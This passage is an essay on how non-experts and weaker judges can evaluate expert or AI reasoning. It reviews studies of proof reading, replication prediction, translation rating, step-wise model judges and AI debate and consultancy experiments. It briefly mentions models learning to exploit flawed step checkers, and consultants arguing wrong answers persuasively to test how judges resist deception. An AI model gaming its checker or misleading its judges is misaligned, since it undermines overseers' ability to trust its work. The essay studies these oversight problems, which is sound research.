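Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since an engineering school grants degrees to people who have learned the methods and facts that its examiners accept. A degree is therefore weak evidence if the examiners are wrong. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession, which raised serious doubts about the expertise of people with impressive credentials.

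An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This difference gives readers a reason to be more cautious about company-sponsored reports, although it doesn't show which reports were wrong, and companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs they expect to look good.

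A novice can't use conflicts of interest to choose between two experts if both have them. The first engineer wants to finish the job, and the second earns money for every mistake he finds. Goldman worries more about biases shared by a whole field, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding. These are harder for an outsider to notice, and they make agreement within the field less informative.

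Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. She can check some of an expert's past answers without being an expert herself, because some claims become easy to check later. In 2001, few people could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there that day will be able to see the answer. Similarly, a patient who couldn't have chosen the right medicine from tens of thousands can notice that the doctor's choice worked. If a doctor succeeds like this repeatedly, luck is an unlikely explanation. The novice can then extend some of her trust to people the doctor trained or recommends.

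A judge can use an expert's track record to check coarse claims without looking at the details, but only if it eventually becomes clear whether the expert's earlier claims were true. A juror can't research the records of expert witnesses. The manager can find out whether the engineer's earlier bridges are still standing, but bad bridges usually stand for years. If each bridge by a careless engineer has a 2% chance of failing within ten years, there is an 82% chance that all ten of his bridges will survive the decade. The manager also needs to know some engineering to decide which of his earlier bridges were similar to this one.

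### Students reading short proofs

Goldman's evidence is meant for novices who can't follow the argument itself. In mathematics, researchers have tested novices who were given the whole argument and had enough training to read it.

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight American undergraduates taking a course on writing proofs. Each student read four short arguments for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Earlier students had written the arguments for a take-home test, and only one argument was a valid proof.

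| Argument | What it does | Students who judged it correctly at first (of 8) | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes many errors and never justifies its conclusion | 4 | 5 |
| B | Proves the theorem | 5 | 8 |
| C | Jumps to the conclusion without a reason | 4 | 6 |
| D | Proves the converse | 2 | 7 |

Argument B works by covering every n that is not a multiple of 3. Such a number has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and in both cases its square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Argument C goes from n² = 3x, for some whole number x, to n × n = 3x, and then to the conclusion that 3 divides n. Every line is true, but the last one doesn't follow from the others without a further fact about 3. The same reasoning with 4 in place of 3 would give a false result, since 4 divides 6² = 36 but does not divide 6. Argument D starts with n being a multiple of 3 and concludes that n² is too, which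 is the converse of the theorem.

Of the students' 32 first judgements, 15 were correct, 8 were wrong and 9 were "unsure". Selden and Selden compare this to guessing, which is a little harsh, since students were right in 15 of the 23 cases where they gave a verdict. But in all 8 wrong judgements, the student accepted a flawed argument. By the end, when "unsure" was no longer an option, 26 of the 32 judgements were correct. The 6 errors were again all false acceptances, making up a quarter of the 24 final judgements on flawed arguments. The overall score was 81%, but a student who rejected every argument would have scored 75%.

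Most students checked one line at a time and noticed mistakes in notation or algebra, but they rarely commented on whether the whole argument supported the theorem. Only two students correctly said that argument D proved the converse, and they were the only two who had proved the theorem themselves earlier in the interview. One student who accepted D at first said she could "see it better than the rest". The students treated a feeling that an argument made sense as an important sign that it was correct.

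Checking details could also mislead students in the other direction. One line of argument A contains four mistakes, but they don't matter, because the next line only repeats an earlier assumption. Most students spent a long time on the faulty line and didn't seem to notice that it was irrelevant. A judge who finds a false fine claim still has to work out whether the coarse claim depends on it.

The students improved a great deal within an hour. The interviewer, who was also their teacher, never told them which arguments were valid, but she asked questions that kept them thinking. One student first called argument D a proof, but after several questions and 30 seconds of silence, she noticed that it never showed that n was a multiple of 3. The sample was tiny, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the questions and how much from rereading the arguments.

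### Where mathematicians look

Selden and Selden assumed that mathematicians would agree almost perfectly about arguments like these, but they didn't test any mathematicians. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) gave the same four arguments and two others to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University. A camera built into the screen recorded where each person looked.

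| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| A, many errors | 0 | 9 |
| B, valid according to Selden and Selden | 7 | 11 |
| C, a missing step | 5 | 4 |
| D, the converse | 0 | 11 |
| E, the integral of 1/x | 6 | 11 |
| F, infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1 | 0 | 8 |

Inglis and Alcock regard purported proofs A, D and F as clearly wrong. The mathematicians rejected them every time, while the students accepted them in 28 of 54 cases, or 52%. Reading time doesn't explain the gap, since the two groups' totals did not differ significantly.

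Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, and mathematicians spent 45%. Both groups spent about six minutes in total on the formulas, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, where the link from one line to the next is usually explained. The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per argument, compared with 53 for the students, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines.

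Argument F shows what they may have been looking for. It starts from the assumption that only finitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying these primes together and adding 4 gives a number that also leaves a remainder of 1 and that none of them divides. The contradiction then depends on the claim that every number with a remainder of 1 has a prime factor with a remainder of 1. This claim is false, because 9 leaves a remainder of 1 but its only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3. The rest of the argument is sound, so a reader has to question this one claim to find the error.

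In F, some lines follow from the line before only if the reader supplies an unstated reason, while others just introduce a definition. Inglis and Alcock counted how often people looked from a line to the one before and back. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times where a reason was needed than where it wasn't, and students did it 5.0 more times. So the students seem to have noticed where a reason was missing but put less effort into finding one. Eye movements can't show whether a reader who looked for a reason found it.

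The theorem in F is true, as is the one that A, B, C and D are meant to prove. Knowing this would not have helped a reader judge whether the arguments were valid. "The theorem is true" and "this argument proves it" are different coarse claims, and Goldman's kinds of evidence are better suited to the first.

Mathematicians disagreed about the other three arguments. Five of the 12 rejected B, and one of them complained that it had most of the ingredients of a proof but in the wrong order. Argument E uses properties of the number e to find the integral of 1/x. One mathematician objected that textbooks usually define logarithms by that integral and then use them to define powers of e, so she couldn't tell what the author was allowed to assume. Mathematicians were more lenient than students on C, perhaps because the missing step follows from a standard fact about prime numbers that they could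 easily supply.

Inglis and Alcock suggest that some mathematicians may have missed problems that others saw, or that mathematicians may not share a single standard for how much a proof can leave out. If their standards differ, calling a proof valid is partly an overall judgment of its quality, based on requirements that nobody has fully written down. Experts might then agree about every line and still disagree about whether the proof is valid.

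### Do mathematicians skim first?

If experts begin by checking an argument's overall structure, novices might be able to learn to do the same as a separate skill. Weber (2008) observed and interviewed eight mathematicians for *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, and several said they first read through a proof for the big picture and then went back for the details.

Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking data showed no sign that mathematicians skim a proof before reading it closely. A reader who skims first should reach the last line early, but on average the mathematicians first looked at it halfway through their reading time. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scanned a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't done so in the study.

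Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos reanalysed the data in 2013 and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that averages hide differences between readings, and that mathematicians had often reached the last line early. Inglis and Alcock (2013), in *Skimming*, replied that one early glance proves little, since a blink or head movement can produce it. In one case that Weber and Mejía-Ramos examined closely, the reader's eyes landed on the last line after 0.6% of the reading time and didn't return until 51%. Inglis and Alcock found that even the quickest reader of that argument was slow for someone skimming, taking about 30% of the reading time to get through it once.

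Both sides accepted that short arguments might not call for skimming. In *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018), ten mathematicians each chose a research paper they had been planning to read. The papers ran from 4 to 53 pages, and the mathematicians read them on a screen for 17 to 65 minutes, as if preparing to write a short published review. Inglis and Alcock counted a reading as a skim if the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the time. None of the ten did this. Inglis and Alcock also looked more closely at how the mathematicians read the first self-contained argument in each paper, and again found no skimming.

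In a survey, however, 92% of mathematicians agreed that it was not uncommon for them to skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line. If each of the ten readers independently had a 92% chance of skimming, the chance that none of them skimmed would be about 1 in 100 billion. This calculation exaggerates the conflict, because people who say they often skim don't necessarily skim every time. Inglis and Alcock also suggest that mathematicians may use "skim" to mean something much slower. A mathematician might count an hour with a 50-page paper as skimming, and check it line by line later or never.

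Weber and Mejía-Ramos's interviews make that last possibility more plausible. For *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011), they asked nine mathematicians how they convinced themselves that a proof was correct. The mathematicians read line by line and considered how the main parts fitted together, but they also relied on the authority of others who had read the proof. In the pair's 2014 survey of 118 mathematicians, published under the same title, respondents said they commonly read published proofs for insight and not to check them. So experts reading each other's work also use the kind of evidence that Goldman recommends to novices. This saves effort, but a reader who accepts a proof because others have accepted it is like the engineer who copies X, and his agreement shouldn't make anyone more confident.

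### Predicting which findings will hold up

Laypeople who read only a short description of a result can sometimes predict better than chance whether it will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to read descriptions of 27 well-known social-science findings and predict whether each would replicate. Large replication projects had already established which ones did.

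The 123 people who read only the descriptions were right 59% of the time. The other 110, who were also told how strong the original evidence was, were right 67% of the time. This second group didn't see the data itself. They saw a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit the claim that an effect exists with how well they fit the claim that it doesn't, along with a short explanation. For example, they were told that a factor of 4.6 counts as moderate evidence.

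According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, Hoogeveen and her co-authors concluded that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate. If so, asking whether a finding sounds plausible can help people judge whether it will replicate. This may work well for findings published by honest researchers, but it does not guarantee that people will reject false claims. A dishonest researcher who knew that readers judged by plausibility could invent plausible results, and readers would reject true but surprising findings.

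Pooling predictions might help. If each of 101 people independently had a 59% chance of being right about a finding, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. But people who read the same description probably share many of their mistakes.

### Half an hour with the web

Intuition is less useful for technical questions in science, and access to a search engine adds little. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer by searching. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, after spending an average of over 30 minutes per question with unrestricted use of the web. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%, so they did about as well as someone who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest.

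These non-experts could open nearly any page, so they mainly lacked knowledge, not access to evidence. They also had more scientific training than ordinary novices, so a manager with none would probably find the questions even harder.

People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% of GPQA questions right, or 74% after allowing for clear mistakes that they identified afterwards. Their answers are therefore far from a perfect standard for judging anyone else. The popular GPQA Diamond subset hides some of this difficulty because it contains only the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The gap between the two groups on this subset is therefore partly a result of how the questions were chosen.

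A non-expert could have raised her score on the full set from 34% to about 65% by copying the answers of one of these specialists. She would have needed to know whom to copy, even without understanding the science.

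## Judging the whole answer or judging it part by part

A non-expert who doesn't know which specialist to copy might still judge a difficult answer better by checking it one piece at a time. It's hard to tell from everyday practice whether this works, because the people who check work in detail are usually also those who know most about it. If an engineer checks every joint and finds a fault that the manager missed when she read the report, the reason could be his training or his method. A fair test keeps the work the same and changes only the training or only the method.

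### Translators, crowd workers and marked errors

Research on translation comes close to such a test. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of judging ten translations of the same news articles. Crowd workers gave each sentence an overall score from 0 to 6, and professional translators did the same. A separate group of professionals marked the errors in each sentence and rated how serious they were. A major error usually counted for 5 points and a minor one for 1, so a sentence with one major mistranslation and two awkward phrases would get 7 points.

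The results for five of the ten translations from English into German were:

| Translation | Crowd workers' overall score | Professionals' overall score | Professionals' error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person B | 5.31 (1st) | 5.16 (1st) | 0.75 (1st) |
| Person A | 5.20 (2nd) | 4.90 (2nd) | 0.91 (2nd) |
| Free paraphrase by linguists | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) | 1.41 (3rd) |
| Best machine | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) | 2.02 (4th) |
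| Worst machine | 4.85 (10th) | 3.32 (10th) | 2.99 (10th) |

The two columns of overall scores show the effect of expertise. The crowd workers' scores for the best and worst translations differ by 0.46, while the professionals' differ by 1.84. The crowd workers also preferred the best machine translation to the free paraphrase, perhaps because literal translations are easier to rate. For translations from Chinese into English, they ranked one of the two human translations seventh out of ten, while the professionals ranked both above all the others.

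The two columns of professionals' results show that more detailed judging hardly changes the rankings. Only one neighbouring pair of the ten German translations swapped places, and the ten English translations kept the same order apart from a tie. So for a coarse claim like "this system translates better than that one", a professional's overall impression of each sentence, averaged over more than a thousand sentences, works about as well as a list of errors.

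The two methods agreed much less about single sentences. Ignoring ties, they put two sentences in the same order about 75% of the time. Their correlation was about 0.5, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). Freitag and colleagues treat the marked errors as the standard, so we can't tell from their data which method was right when the two disagreed. Different people also used each method, and some of them would have disagreed even with the same method. Marking errors doesn't remove differences in strictness. Among the six professionals who marked the English translations, the strictest recorded 79% more error points than the most lenient, although they didn't all read the same articles.

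### Agreement about long summaries

People often agree more when they judge smaller pieces. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of judging whether 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles were faithful to the originals. In one, three people each scored the whole summary. In the other, three people judged whether the original supported each clause, and the summary's score was the percentage of clauses they accepted. Judging by clause reduced the typical spread between raters, on a 100-point scale, from 18.5 points to 6.8 for the stories and from 14.0 to 7.8 on average across all the material. Both methods ranked the sources of the summaries in the same order.

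Some of this improvement may come from averaging alone. Suppose each rater has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each of 20 clauses. Their scores would then have a standard deviation of

100 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 20) ≈ 6.7

although they would be making two mistakes per summary. Agreement also doesn't show that the raters are right, since they may share a blind spot.

The average is useful for checking only some coarse claims. A summary with one invented clause out of 20 scores 95, which fairly measures how much of it is supported but hides the fact that "this summary contains no errors" is false. For the same reason, checking a sample of clauses works better for estimating how much of a summary is supported than for confirming that it has no errors. When Krishna and colleagues used only a random half of the clause judgements, the summaries stayed in much the same order. But if a summary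 has a single bad clause, checking a random half of its clauses misses the error half the time.

In a separate test, the researchers changed names or reversed the meaning in 50 clauses and asked people to tell altered clauses from unaltered ones. People were right 93% of the time. Highlighting the relevant passages of the original didn't help, and accuracy was 92% even when the researchers picked the passages by hand. Almost all the raters who answered a later questionnaire said they needed to read the whole original before judging any clause, so breaking the summary into pieces made each decision smaller but still required the judge to understand the whole source.

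Some errors can't be seen in a single piece. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that people who rate a translation one sentence at a time can't detect errors that only the surrounding sentences reveal. For example, if a translator gives the same character two different names, each sentence may look fine by itself.

### One planted error in a long piece of research

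Model judges can also consider the whole answer or each part separately when they assess research agents, which are AI systems that search for information over many steps and write a report. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested such judges by planting a single error in an agent's work, such as a citation that doesn't support its claim. The judge scored the original and altered versions separately, and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score.

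When judges saw the whole record of an agent's work or the whole report, the best success rates were 45.7% for errors in reasoning, 54.5% for errors in tool use and 47.5% for errors in the final report. The researchers then showed four of the judges only the altered step and the steps before it, or only the altered passage of the report. They also varied whether the judge gave one overall score or followed a scoring guide with separate marks for qualities such as relevance. Each cell below gives the success rate when judges saw the whole, then when they saw the part.

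| Judge | Reasoning record, no guide | Reasoning record, with guide | Final report, no guide | Final report, with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6% → 25.7% | 0.7% → 20.0% | 10.5% → 25.4% | 14.5% → 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% → 34.3% | 0% → 21.4% | 14.5% → 37.6% | 39.5% → 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% → 56.4% | 37.1% → 55.7% | 32.0% → 34.8% | 38.0% → 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% → 55.7% | 24.1% → 55.4% | 12.5% → 23.2% | 32.5% → 56.9% |

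Judging the part was better in every case. Every gain above 30 percentage points was for reasoning records. Gains for final reports ranged from 2.8 to 24.4 points.

A judge would probably gain less in practice than these figures suggest, because the researchers had already found the error and shown it to the judge. Without that help, a judge would have to examine every step and might also find fault with steps that were fine. The scoring rule also puts whole-record judging at a disadvantage. One bad step in a long record may not lower a score from 4 out of 5 to 3, and a tie counts as a failure. Qwen3-32B's 0% therefore doesn't mean that it scored the flawed versions higher.

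Scoring guides helped every judge on final reports, and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on passages from 23.2% to 56.9%. On single reasoning steps, they made almost no difference to the two stronger judges and hurt the weaker ones. Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 34.3% to 21.4%. *Time to REFLECT* suggests that a guide turns one decision into several, and for each the judge must follow a long record and distinguish similar kinds of error. A weak judge may do worse with more detailed instructions because it can't carry them out.

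GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also better at detecting some faults when given the whole report. These included drifting off topic, which is harder to detect in a passage that reads well by itself, and summarizing earlier findings without identifying what was missing from them.

The advantage of judging parts seems to be smaller when the judge has to find the weak part itself. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FineVerify*, studied search questions with several requirements, such as finding a novelist who was born in Lisbon, trained as a doctor and won a particular prize. A model listed the requirements and checked each of four proposed answers against all of them. When at least one of the four was correct, GPT-5-mini picked a correct one 90.7% of the time this way, compared with 87.1% when it gave each answer a single score. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 94.1% and 92.0%. The single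 score was also meant to reflect how many requirements an answer met, so the main difference was whether the model had to write down a verdict on each requirement.

The rule for missing evidence mattered more. Zhao and colleagues normally gave an answer no credit for a requirement if the model found no evidence either way. When they gave full credit instead, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 60.5% to 50.5%.

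### Checking every step of an olympiad solution

Mathematics gives researchers a clearer standard for judging each part. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

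The researchers then tested 29 models as judges of the same steps. GPT-5 did best, with an average of 86.5% across correct and incorrect steps. The weakest judges accepted nearly every step. The published scores for Llama 3.3 70B imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only about 10% of the incorrect ones. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only a single input. The human experts marked the step wrong, but Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without mentioning the gap.

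Pandit and colleagues also asked each model to judge solutions in two ways. It either named the first wrong step or gave a verdict on every step, from which they identified the first step it rejected. They scored both methods out of 100 by combining how often the judge passed correct solutions with how often it located the first error in flawed ones.

| Judge | Asked for the first error | Asked about every step |
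|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.3 | 29.1 |

Judging every step helped the two strongest of these models and hurt the other two. The scoring guides for research agents had a similar effect. Pandit and colleagues suggest that step-by-step judging makes a judge inspect each step more closely, which helps only if the judge can assess the step.

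Reasoning for longer also helped the model gpt-oss-20B, whose score for judging steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick attempts made almost no difference, probably because the attempts shared many of the same mistakes.

To test whether checking a solution is easier for a model than writing one, Pandit and colleagues had each of the three reasoners judge its own solutions. For nearly every problem, the share of steps it judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a reason to hope that a judge need not be as powerful as the reasoner it checks.

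But this comparison sets a low standard. A judge who passes every step without reading it is right as often as the reasoner. To beat the reasoner, the judge only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones, so it could still accept most of the wrong steps. The models were also checking their own work, so this part of the study doesn't show what a weaker judge could do. Across all the judges, those that were worse at solving such problems themselves tended to catch fewer errors.

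### When small mistakes add up

A judge who assesses single steps well can still be unreliable about a whole argument. Suppose an argument has twenty necessary steps, and the judge assesses each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty verdicts are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To get all twenty right 90% of the time, the judge would need to be about 99.5% accurate on each step.

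*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* builds the same multiplication into its scores.

In this 2025 paper, a solution's score is the product of the model's probabilities that each step is correct. If the model gives every step 95%, a five-step solution scores 77% and a twenty-step solution scores 36%, even if both are flawless.

A wrong verdict on one step doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict on the whole. The effect depends on how the judge combines the steps, as these calculations for a twenty-step argument show:

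| Judge and rule | Accepts a sound argument | Accepts an argument with one false step |
|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate on each step, rejects if any step fails | 36% | 2% |
| 95% accurate, rejects only if two or more steps fail | 74% | 40% |
| 95% accurate, rejects only if a step fails two independent checks | 95% | 9% |
| Passes 98% of sound steps, catches 10% of false ones, rejects if any step fails | 67% | 61% |

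The first judge rarely accepts a false claim but rejects most true ones. Ignoring a single failed step lets the judge accept more true claims, but it also lets through many arguments that one false step invalidates. This rule would work better for a conclusion with low sensitivity, which can still hold despite a few errors. Checking each failed step again works well if the second check is independent, though the votes of gpt-oss-20B suggest that a model's second check often isn't. The last judge is about as lenient as Llama 3.3 70B was on the olympiad solutions, and its verdict on the whole argument is almost uninformative.

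The research organization Ought tested step-by-step judging with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step. Some judges estimated how likely a sub-claim was, given the quotations, and others estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the procedure accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

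The results for 49 claims depended heavily on how Ought combined the judges' estimates. With settings chosen after seeing the data, the procedure was right 69% of the time. Much like the strict judge in the table, it accepted only 1 of the 25 false claims but also only 10 of the 24 true ones. With two other settings, accuracy was 59% and 55%, compared with 51% for calling every claim false.

Judges often failed to notice that evidence for a claim was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations from the review,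 and no quotation could show that the evidence was missing.

Short quotations also left out necessary context. In another review, the words "kids" and "brats" seemed to support the claim that a film's activists were in high school. The activists were actually immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and didn't fit into a short quotation. True claims could fail for the same reason, since a critic can spend two paragraphs making a film sound good without saying so in any one sentence.

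Nobody in the experiment was asked to judge the whole argument, so it doesn't show that people would have done better that way. Some judges saw the main claim with quotations but no sub-claims. Their verdicts were right 65% of the time, also with settings chosen afterwards, and Ought couldn't tell whether this really differed from 69%. Ought's staff also wrote the claims and arguments, so claims from other sources might give different results.

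### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A judge who looks only at the final answer avoids these small verdicts, but may accept bad reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 16/26 into 1/2, which is wrong. A teacher with a calculator can confirm the first answer without learning that the pupil doesn't understand fractions.

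Language models also give bad arguments for correct conclusions. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write arguments about whether 648 computer programs worked. Programmers found problems in 323 of the arguments that reached the right verdict, or about half.

Such flaws are hard to find. Recchia and colleagues compared different experts' accounts of what was wrong with the same argument. The accounts matched for 60% of the arguments in a broad set, but for only 26% of the flawed arguments with a correct conclusion. A correct conclusion may encourage a judge to stop looking for flaws when a wrong one would have given her a reason to continue. Some mismatches may also reflect disagreement about what counts as a flaw.

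In the early 2020s, researchers began comparing these two kinds of checking as ways to train models. Outcome supervision rewards a model for a correct final answer, and process supervision rewards it for correct steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) concluded that outcome supervision was enough to keep wrong answers low and needed fewer human labels. It also found that feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, helped keep errors in the reasoning low.

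In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues tried process supervision on harder competition problems, using 800,000 human labels for individual steps. According to Recchia and colleagues, the process-supervised model solved 78% of the test problems, substantially more than a model trained with outcome supervision. So on those problems, feedback on the steps improved the final answers too.

Human labels for steps are expensive, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes how later researchers tried to avoid them, some by generating labels automatically and others by using formal verification tools to train the models that check steps. It often isn't clear whether an AI agent's action is correct when the agent takes it, so researchers estimate this from the eventual outcome. Pandit and colleagues criticize many step-checking models for estimating whether a step could lead to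 the right answer instead of whether it is valid, since an incorrect step can still lead to a right answer. One such model scored 78.3 at finding first errors on an older set of problems and 37.3 on the olympiad solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that a model trained to score well with an imperfect step checker can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

Better reasoners can still reach correct answers through bad reasoning. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a pilot in which models debated the answers to mathematics problems and the judge ruled only on the final answer. The written reasoning was often illogical even though the answer was correct. The models might have memorized the answers, so the researchers collected olympiad problems from the previous few months of 2026. Models still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. The paper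 gives no counts, so it is unclear how often this happens.

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate was a poor way to supervise final answers in mathematics. If a critic proves that step 4 is invalid, the judge learns of a real flaw in the solution, but the final answer may still be right. They suggest using detailed marking schemes instead, so that the judge can rule on each part of the solution.

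A right answer is stronger evidence of sound reasoning when unsound reasoning is less likely to produce it. Suppose half of a reasoner's solutions are sound and always give the right answer, while the other half are unsound and amount to guessing. If the question is yes or no, a right answer raises the chance that the reasoning is sound from 50% to 67%. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a right answer raises it to 99.9%. The olympiad pilot suggests that 99.9% would be far too high for some models, because they can find the answer by a method other than the steps they write down.

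A reliable final-answer check can therefore settle whether the answer is right. For some problems, it is also far easier than judging the steps, as the theorem about circuits showed. But it can't establish that the reasoning is valid or that the same method will work on the next problem. If the manager parks 40 tonnes of lorries on the new bridge and it holds, she knows that it can carry 40 tonnes that day, even if the engineer's calculations are full of mistakes. She still doesn't know whether it will carry that weight after ten winters. She can't test that in advance, so she needs the calculations to be right.

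## Human judges in AI debates and consultancies

If the manager can't check the engineer's calculations, she could listen to two engineers argue about them. Judges listened to similar arguments in the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran in 2019, mainly to try out rules for debate. Later researchers measured how often a debate leads people to the right answer.

### Short debates about long stories

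In an early experiment, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text. The arguments didn't help them choose the right answer. The same group then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and that didn't help either.

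One story in that second study is about an alien ship that traps a group of people, and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. A professional writer defended the wrong answer by arguing that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed, and another writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The 16 judges could also look at the story, but had at most five minutes for each judgement.

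When the judges saw the story and some excerpts from it, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. The difference was not significant. In both conditions, judges saw excerpts that the writers had picked to support their arguments, so the experiment measured only what the arguments added to the evidence, not the value of having someone find it.

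### Quotations from a hidden text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges answered questions about a story they couldn't see. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read the story and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judges said how likely each answer was and decided whether to continue, though each extra round slightly lowered their score. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates. In consultancies, where a single person defended an answer that was wrong half the time, judges were right 74% of the time. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies.

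The judges' mistakes had different causes in the two formats. In 46% of the debates they misjudged, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the consultancies they misjudged, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from them. More skilful debaters should make the first problem rarer, while more skilful consultants should make the second more common. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the two formats did equally well. The comparison was also not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy four months after they started collecting debates.

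In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used newer language models as the debaters and consultants, again with science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't see.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the reasoners more persuasive, for example by having a model write up to 16 versions of an argument and using the one another model rated most convincing. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, more persuasive debaters led to more correct verdicts, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than its opponent. More persuasive consultants led to fewer correct verdicts. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right only 50% of the time, since the consultant defends the wrong answer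 half the time.

### Missing pages and assigned answers

The judges in these experiments lacked the story, but Khan and colleagues describe them as "otherwise as capable" as the debaters. With the full text and enough time, people answer at least 89% of such questions correctly. With debate, the judges answered 88% correctly, which shows that two opponents can give a judge most of the evidence she is missing, as long as she can understand it once she sees it.

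These experiments therefore mainly test a gap in access, not the gap in knowledge that keeps the manager from following the load calculations. Software can confirm that a sentence appears in a story, but it can't confirm for her that the engineer chose the right formula. Michael and colleagues excluded questions that a reader could answer from one or two sentences, so their judges had to weigh several passages against each other, but those passages came from short stories written for the general public.

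The gap between debate and consultancy also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Suppose a judge believes a consultant 90% of the time when he is right and 42% of the time when he is wrong. If the researchers make him defend the wrong answer half the time, her accuracy is

(90% + 58%) / 2 = 74%

If he chooses his own answer and is right 90% of the time, the same judge's accuracy is

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 58% ≈ 87%

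The judge would reach 90% accuracy by believing everything the consultant said. An accuracy of 84% in debate would be higher than the first figure and lower than the other two. But the judge is no better at catching errors in the second case than in the first, because she accepts 42% of the wrong answers in both.

Michael and colleagues chose the even split to represent a worst case, in which a model trained on human approval has learned to sound right whether or not it is. This is a sensible way to test whether a judge can resist deception, but it can't show that people would do better using a debate than asking a model that is usually right.

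### An adviser who is usually right

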